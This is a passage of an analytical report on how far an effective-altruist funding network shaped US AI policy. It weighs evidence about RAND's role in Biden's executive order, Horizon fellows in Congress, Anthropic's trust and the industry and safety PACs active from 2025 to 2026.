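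Some officials probably agreed with RAND before it wrote anything. Matheny and Alstott had worked in the Biden White House until 2022, and Matheny had brought in Ben Buchanan to work on AI policy. The Washington Examiner, which obtained documents about Buchanan's appointment, points out that such ties do not show that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". These points weaken the case that Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants bought the order's wording. They weaken Bordelon's broader case less, because Matheny and Buchanan had both come from CSET, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

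RAND therefore had a real part in section 4, and probably wrote first drafts of the reporting rules. But licensing, the measure its people had pushed hardest, is missing. By his own account, Alstott had shared his licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers by April 2023. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Hiday told Politico that Alstott wanted the proposal kept private "because it was not yet final". Matheny publicly recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in The Washington Post.

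The order has no licensing system, and the third row of the table shows how far short of one it fell. The reasons may be legal as well as political, since forbidding companies to release a product is a much bigger step than requiring them to hand over information, and would probably have needed an act of Congress. Alstott's April proposal may have had more effect in Congress, where Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced a licensing plan five months later. But Sam Altman of OpenAI had also called for licenses, and no available account links the senators' plan to Alstott's proposal.

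### Did a fellow change a bill?

None of the Politico articles identifies a clause that a Horizon fellow wrote, added or removed. The October article said fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". Its evidence was an Open Philanthropy web page saying that fellows would do such work, and photographs of two fellows at a Senate forum. In responses typical of congressional offices, Senator Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator "is the decider" and his fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee said its fellow worked under its policy staff to advance the committee's priorities.

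Later reporting adds little evidence that the network changed policy. Horizon's profile of the House Foreign Affairs fellow comes closest, but it describes work on chip export controls without showing that the fellow changed them. Buchanan is a stronger case of individual influence, since Semafor, as cited by the Examiner, called him "one of the key architects" of Biden's restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But he was a White House official on leave from Georgetown, not a Horizon fellow in a congressional office.

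The fellows may have had an effect despite the lack of evidence. Aides draft memos and bill text in private, and their bosses take the credit. Earlier drafts, dated memos or a former colleague's account could show what a fellow changed, but a reporter would rarely get them. Even a clear difference between offices with and without fellows would be hard to interpret, because senators who already worry about AI are more likely to want a fellow who works on it.

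Politico does show that the network's concerns reached important members of Congress. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Senator Mike Rounds, who had one AI staffer funded by Open Philanthropy and another funded by tech companies, told reporters in December 2023 that the thought of AI-assisted biological war kept him awake. But in the same conversation, he said he would not significantly slow American companies while Chinese firms raced ahead. One of Bordelon's anonymous researchers describes this limit more generally in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, saying that "scary hyperbole" works in the first two meetings, but that the subject then "falls off their mind" unless the visitor brings something a policymaker can do.

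### Bias, privacy and workers in the order

Although RAND helped with the text, the order shows little sign that concern about catastrophe crowded out present-day harms. Section 4, which covers catastrophic risks, takes up roughly a quarter of the order's 36 pages, and it also covers AI-generated sexual images of real people, the labeling of synthetic content, and cybersecurity at banks. Safety and security is one of eight guiding principles. Workers' rights, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy are also among the eight, and each of those four has its own section of instructions to agencies.

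Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, had worked over the summer to keep the White House's attention on algorithmic bias. After the signing, she said she and her organization were "thrilled" by the order's attention to current problems, such as its call for the housing secretary to examine whether using AI to screen tenants could break housing law. Reed seems to have worried at least as much about fraud as about extinction. A meeting with Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit Reed had helped set up, had alarmed him, and he said voice cloning kept him up at night. He said the White House worried about homemade bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do".

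Page counts can mislead, though, because the reporting rules were the order's main direct demand on private AI developers, while the parts on bias and privacy mostly told agencies to write guidance or enforce existing laws. A critic could fairly say that the order took stronger measures on catastrophic risk. The order's defenders could reply that the Defense Production Act gave Biden a way to demand security information, while a general privacy law had to come from Congress.

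A broad privacy bill died in Congress in 2022 because Republicans wanted it to override California's law and California Democrats did not. At that time, only two of the Open Philanthropy program's first fifteen fellows had gone to Congress. Suresh Venkatasubramanian's argument that Congress gets "one shot" at technology may still be right, but it does not explain why this bill failed.

### The industry pushes back

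In December 2023, Robin Hanson said in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that technologists who disagreed with effective altruists had no "funding or organizations to make a counter-position". *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported the opposite in May 2024. In it, Bordelon described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, with the chipmaker Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

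Representative Ted Lieu said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out. Later, as co-chair of the House AI Task Force, he told Politico that fear of frontier models was not enough and that before legislating he would have to know what specific danger Congress meant to prevent. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, called licensing "the wrong path" and thought skepticism about it was spreading. He said AI could do serious damage, but not through "an army of evil robots". Senator Todd Young, whose office had hosted a Horizon biosecurity fellow, said people who learned more about the models grew more comfortable that the government's existing steps were "by-and-large appropriate".

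Bordelon credited the industry's campaign with some of this change, but his evidence has the same weakness as it did for effective altruists. He showed that lobbyists met lawmakers and that some lawmakers then sounded less worried. But Lieu had already been noncommittal when the Future of Life Institute's researcher pressed him in November 2023. He may have found the argument about catastrophic risk too vague to legislate on.

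Congress has not passed a licensing law, and the executive order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Another order told officials to review every policy, rule and action that agencies had taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

Some of the government's AI testing continued under the Trump administration, which kept the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 Congress approved $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million to expand the center. Effective altruists had wanted more government testing, but so had many other people, and the center has no power to deny licenses.

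### Money and access since 2025

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk up to October 2023 and the value of Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute add up to almost exactly $1 billion, although Sacks may have reached his figure differently. This total is a poor measure of political power, because Open Philanthropy's part covers work well beyond Washington and the institute had spent only $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023.

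The industry directed its money much more directly at elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it does not coordinate with candidates), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its contributors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the AI company Perplexity, according to CNBC reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. A connected group, Build American AI, started a separate $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy.

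Fortune (2025) says that the super PAC hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped unseat a skeptical senator in 2024. Fairshake's group of committees had raised $78 million by December 2023, as Derek Robertson noted in the Politico newsletter that carried Schreckinger's interview with Bordelon. Research grants and fellows' salaries can change what an office knows, but they can't threaten a senator's seat as this kind of spending can.

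Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which passed the House in 2025 but failed in the Senate after opposition from both parties. The Wall Street Journal reported that some states have since adopted safety rules, including policies that nonprofits tied to effective altruism had championed. The movement may have lasting influence in those states, though the groups' support does not by itself show that they got the laws passed.

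The industry's access to the president was most obvious in May 2026, when the White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign an order on advanced AI. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe the order as so deferential that it disclaimed any mandatory authority. Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg each spoke to Trump in the hours before the ceremony, and Trump withdrew the order. Tech Policy Press cites a source who told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, notes that much of Trump's movement favors AI regulation, so the callers prevailed over some of his supporters as well as effective altruists.

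Trump issued a version of the order on 2 June. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes it as, on its face, a cybersecurity measure that tells agencies to evaluate advanced cyber capabilities and share information about vulnerabilities.

The claim that the network "took over Washington" was therefore too strong even in October 2023, when the fellows held posts but were not known to have produced any legislation, and later events have weakened it further. The network got into AI policy early, when few others were paying for staff, and it helped write one set of federal reporting rules, which the next president revoked. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, who was critical of the movement, gave a more accurate assessment that December, when he told Bordelon that the network's work was "not a bad early effort".

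## Whether the organizations changed how they operate

Within eight months of Politico's first article, two people who connected the network to Anthropic had left their posts there, and two allied nonprofits had begun to lobby Congress openly. But Open Philanthropy kept giving to RAND, Horizon kept placing fellows, and Horizon's largest donors became harder to identify. Only Jason Matheny's departure from Anthropic's trust looks much like a response to the criticism, since the other changes have more likely explanations.

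### Questions from Congress

Six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST on 14 December 2023 about the research grants it was planning for its new AI Safety Institute, complaining of secrecy among other things. In Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a committee spokesperson said NIST had told staff on 2 November that it meant to fund two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention these plans at a public session on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

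The lawmakers also doubted the research. They said findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not improved through expert criticism, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee. In a footnote, they cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as an example of work without academic peer review. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* reports that they also wanted to avoid paying for invalid tests or for research that companies kept secret.

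Bordelon's article on RAND and the executive order came out a day after the lawmakers' letter, so it can't have prompted the letter. The October article may have made the committee's staff warier of RAND, but a grant awarded without a competition could have drawn complaints whoever received it. The lawmakers didn't name RAND, but Politico's two unnamed sources did. One of them worked on policy for a major tech company, which may have had its own interest in the dispute. RAND did not answer Politico's questions. NIST said that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions, so it is unclear whether RAND ever got the money.

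The signers wanted different things from AI policy. Foushee had dismissed existential risk as science fiction two months earlier because she wanted Congress to work on privacy and equity. Jay Obernolte, who also signed, later opposed licensing as the wrong way to regulate AI. But they agreed that the evidence for catastrophe was thin and that NIST should not fund more research on it without a competition.

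Senator Ted Cruz's letter to Matheny in September 2024 was more hostile and relied heavily on Bordelon's reporting. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in the executive order and to name everyone who had worked on it. He also asked who at RAND had been paid by another organization since January 2021, which would include Horizon's fellows. Cruz's party was in the minority, so he could not compel an answer on his own. A year later, RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which addresses only part of Cruz's first question.

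Cruz wrongly called Matheny a current member of Anthropic's trust, which Matheny had left nine months earlier. He also wrongly described Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But his figure of $16 million for Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND for work on AI matches the grant records, unlike Politico's count.

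Cruz also used the reporting to oppose rules against misinformation, which many of Bordelon's sources would have disliked. Deborah Raji had complained that talk of extinction drew lawmakers away from bias and misinformation, and she feared Congress would neglect such rules. Cruz treated both sets of concerns, about extinction and about bias and misinformation, as a single pretext for censorship. He quoted remarks to reporters in which Vice President Kamala Harris had counted disinformation among the threats from AI.

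### Posts and shares at Anthropic

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, it said it had chosen Matheny and the other four trustees after a year-long search and that they would serve one-year terms. The trust was to elect a majority of the company's board within four years, so Matheny would have helped choose the directors of an AI company while running a think tank that advised the government on rules for such companies.

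He left after about three months. Anthropic said he left to preempt any conflict with RAND's policy work. But RAND had been doing that work before he joined, and in October its spokesperson had defended his post to Politico and said RAND had reviewed it for conflicts. The main change since then was greater attention. Politico had published its first article, President Biden had signed an order that RAND helped write, and NIST was reportedly planning to give RAND a grant.

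Matheny may also have left because of the crisis at OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November and took him back within days. Tasha McCauley, a supporter of effective altruism and an adjunct researcher at RAND, left that board as a result. The crisis gave anyone with a say over an AI company's directors reason to reconsider the job. Matheny may have had several of these reasons, but the one Anthropic gave is close to what the critics Politico quoted had been saying, so the coverage probably contributed. Another trustee, Paul Christiano, resigned in April 2024 to run AI safety at the government's new institute, whereas Matheny's job at RAND had not changed.

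Luke Muehlhauser's departure from Anthropic's board in May 2024 is weaker evidence. He left seven months after the first article, saying he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, and Anthropic had planned for the trust to fill his seat eventually. Open Philanthropy may also have wanted some distance from the company. Whatever the reason, the person who recommended Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants no longer helped govern a company that AI policy would affect.

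The grants changed less. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million on Muehlhauser's recommendation, again for Matheny to spend at his discretion. The sum was much smaller than the 2023 gifts, but Matheny put it into the same two uses as the April 2023 gift.

In 2025, Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic shares to his charity. This is better seen as keeping a promise, since he had told Politico in 2023 that any returns would go to philanthropy. American donors also usually avoid capital gains tax when they donate shares that have risen in value. The transfer answers the objection that he might personally get rich from rules that favored Anthropic.

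Moving the Anthropic shares to a charity does not remove the conflict of interest, because the charity now has a stake in the company. Bass (2026), who criticizes Anthropic on X, says that the shares went to the Good Ventures Foundation, grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and make up most of its portfolio. He concludes that the many AI safety groups living on this money cannot afford to let Anthropic fail. The valuation is Bass's own, and he overstates his conclusion when he puts METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on "Anthropic's payroll". By his own account, the money reaches METR through foundations that own or depend on the shares. Researchers will also seldom lose a grant because Anthropic's share price falls. But if Bass is roughly right about the portfolio, Good Ventures has a far larger financial interest in Anthropic than Moskovitz had when Politico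 first wrote about him. The foundation could reduce that interest by selling shares.

### Open lobbying and a new name

The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and each spent nearly $100,000 on lobbying in the fourth quarter. Bordelon called this an escalation, because groups worried about extinction had until then "tended to operate under the radar". The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to require permits for "high-risk" systems, make developers liable for "severe harms", and let regulators pause projects in an emergency. Critics again complained about regulatory capture and distraction.

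Lobbying is more transparent than the fellowships, though, because registered lobbyists have to report their clients, the issues they work on and what they earn or spend. The groups probably hired lobbyists because they wanted a law and Congress was holding forums on AI and senators were proposing licenses, not to satisfy the critics Politico quoted. The fellowships continued alongside the lobbying.

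Safety advocates have since become more openly involved in politics. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that political action committees favoring AI safety had become "a major funding force". Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, had reported no new donations in the latest quarter. The industry no longer accounts for nearly all election spending on AI, as it did when Leading the Future launched in 2025.

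Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that the name reflects its "growing multidonor orientation". The organization directed more than $1 billion in 2025, its highest total, and more than doubled the amount from donors other than Good Ventures.

That shift had causes that predated the articles. Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's largest donors until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, which left the movement even more dependent on Moskovitz. By late 2024 Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 other philanthropists. Good Ventures had also told Open Philanthropy's staff that it was not the right funder for some right-of-center work on AI policy, so they took such proposals to other donors. These donors became more useful once Republicans had won the White House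 and both houses of Congress.

Politico's coverage may have made a new name more attractive to Open Philanthropy, but the timing doesn't suggest that it was the main reason. If Open Philanthropy hoped to shed its critics by changing its name, it failed, because they now use both names.

### Horizon's donors and fellows

Horizon's money is now harder to trace. In 2023, almost all of the gifts that Grantable found in tax filings came from Good Ventures. For 2024, it lists about $11.5 million, none of it from Good Ventures. Roughly 95 percent of that came through the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which manage donor-advised funds. The filings name these two organizations but not the people who recommended the gifts, so the money could have come from new donors or from Moskovitz by another route.

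Former congressman David Skaggs had asked for full disclosure of who was behind the fellows, but on this evidence outsiders knew less about Horizon's 2024 funders than about its 2023 funders. Horizon was already using this route before Politico's series. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also manages donor-advised funds, gave it $6.5 million in 2022.

According to a profile by fundsforNGOs (2026), Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money. That would rule out the arrangement AAAS made in 2023, when tech companies helped pay for its Senate fellows, but it would still allow money from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares.

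The clearest change in how Horizon describes the applicants it wants came before Politico's coverage, when it dropped the wording about global catastrophic risks. In its call for the 2027 fellowship, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon asks for people who want to work on "the hardest problems in emerging technology policy".

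Horizon still lets hosts decide what fellows work on, and some have assigned them to subjects that Horizon's early funders care about, which Tim Stretton would have barred. One fellow, at the Commerce Department's export control bureau, studied whether export controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Another worked for Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The Washington Examiner reported that, during that fellowship, Banks's office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's drafted letters questioning Nvidia's business with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write it. The fellow may have contributed to the bill, but a senator already worried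 about China would also have had good reason to want such a fellow.

The program has grown since its first 15 fellows in 2022. According to an undated assessment by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, it had placed more than 50 while Biden was still president. Horizon's 2023 tax filing shows 11 employees and $4.2 million in expenses, and Grantable lists $5.2 million for the following year. Horizon says that more than 90 percent of its alumni have stayed in policy work. Its hosts include the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

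Congress has done little to make such programs unnecessary. As of October 2026, no House member appeared to have their own staffer working only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Moran, a Republican, was about to hire what looked like the first. Remco Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he would prefer Congress to hire its own experts. Until it does, a member who wants one will often have to accept someone paid by an outside organization.

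### The charge since 2025

David Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk, when he attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025. Roytburg reported her estimate that Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried had put more than $1 billion into the field, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source. Sacks argued that this money had turned Americans against AI. As evidence, he cited polls in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

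That comparison shows very little. The two countries differ in politics, press and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people see a new technology. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If he was right, the donors can't have manufactured most of the distrust. His point is weaker now that fear of extinction has spread. A Politico poll in 2026 found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The donors may have contributed to that fear, but so have the heads of the leading AI companies, who have given similar warnings.

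Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answered Sacks by stressing AI's "enormous potential" for science and economic growth, but added that leaders "across the political spectrum" also saw unprecedented risks and that Open Philanthropy supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on them. In 2023 the organization had mostly defended its motives and emphasized its distance from the fellows. Now it was also trying to show that it wasn't against technology or on the Democrats' side.

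The second of those was harder to show. In late April 2026, the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, published a report about donors linked to effective altruism and Anthropic. Its summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, puts their political donations at more than $611 million, with 99.8 percent going to Democrats. Moskovitz accounts for $135 million of that, none of which went to Republicans. His personal campaign donations are separate from his foundation's grants, and Horizon has placed more fellows with Republicans in Congress than with Democrats. But a Republican lawmaker could reasonably want to know about those donations before taking on a fellow whose salary came from Moskovitz's money.

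The $43 billion in the title is a much worse guide to the network's power. Nearly $38 billion of it consists of pledges, largely promises by Anthropic's founders to give away most of their shares, and their value depends on what the shares sell for. Of the $5.9 billion that the donors have already given, $3.9 billion is grants from Coefficient Giving, apparently for all its causes, including global health and farm animals. The $43 billion also includes money from Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Reed Hastings of Netflix, who fit only loosely into a network of effective altruists. Political donations make up only about a tenth of the money already given. Yet in announcing the report, the Bull Moose Project said that the groups had spent the entire $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes".

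The figures soon appeared in a New York Post article, quoted by Pixel Envy, alongside comments from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the pro-industry campaign group connected to Leading the Future. Leamer complained about his opponents' money and accused a "huge ecosystem" of spreading doom without caring whether America fell behind.

By September 2026 the attacks on effective altruism had spread to the Department of War, which posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes such attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit wider worries about AI before those worries lead to legislation. A month later, Wang (2026) wrote in *INVESTIGATION*, published in the student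 newspaper the Stanford Review, that effective altruists had made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

Most of the critics Bordelon named in 2023 wanted a different kind of AI rules, on bias, privacy and misinformation. Opponents of regulation could easily adopt their objections to the network's money and to regulatory capture, because neither objection requires wanting any rules. The Washington Examiner reused Stretton's remarks about conflicts of interest almost unchanged, and Sacks accused Anthropic of "sophisticated regulatory capture". The complaint about distraction was less useful to opponents of regulation, since it only makes sense for someone who wants the government to act on present-day harms.

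Some people who want tighter limits on AI still object to the network's ties to the industry. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (November 2026), Williams argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies to slow AI down and that "humanists" should lead instead. Wang, by contrast, saw a movement organized to slow AI down. Each view has some evidence, because Open Philanthropy has funded both safety research at leading AI companies and groups that want the government to restrain those companies.
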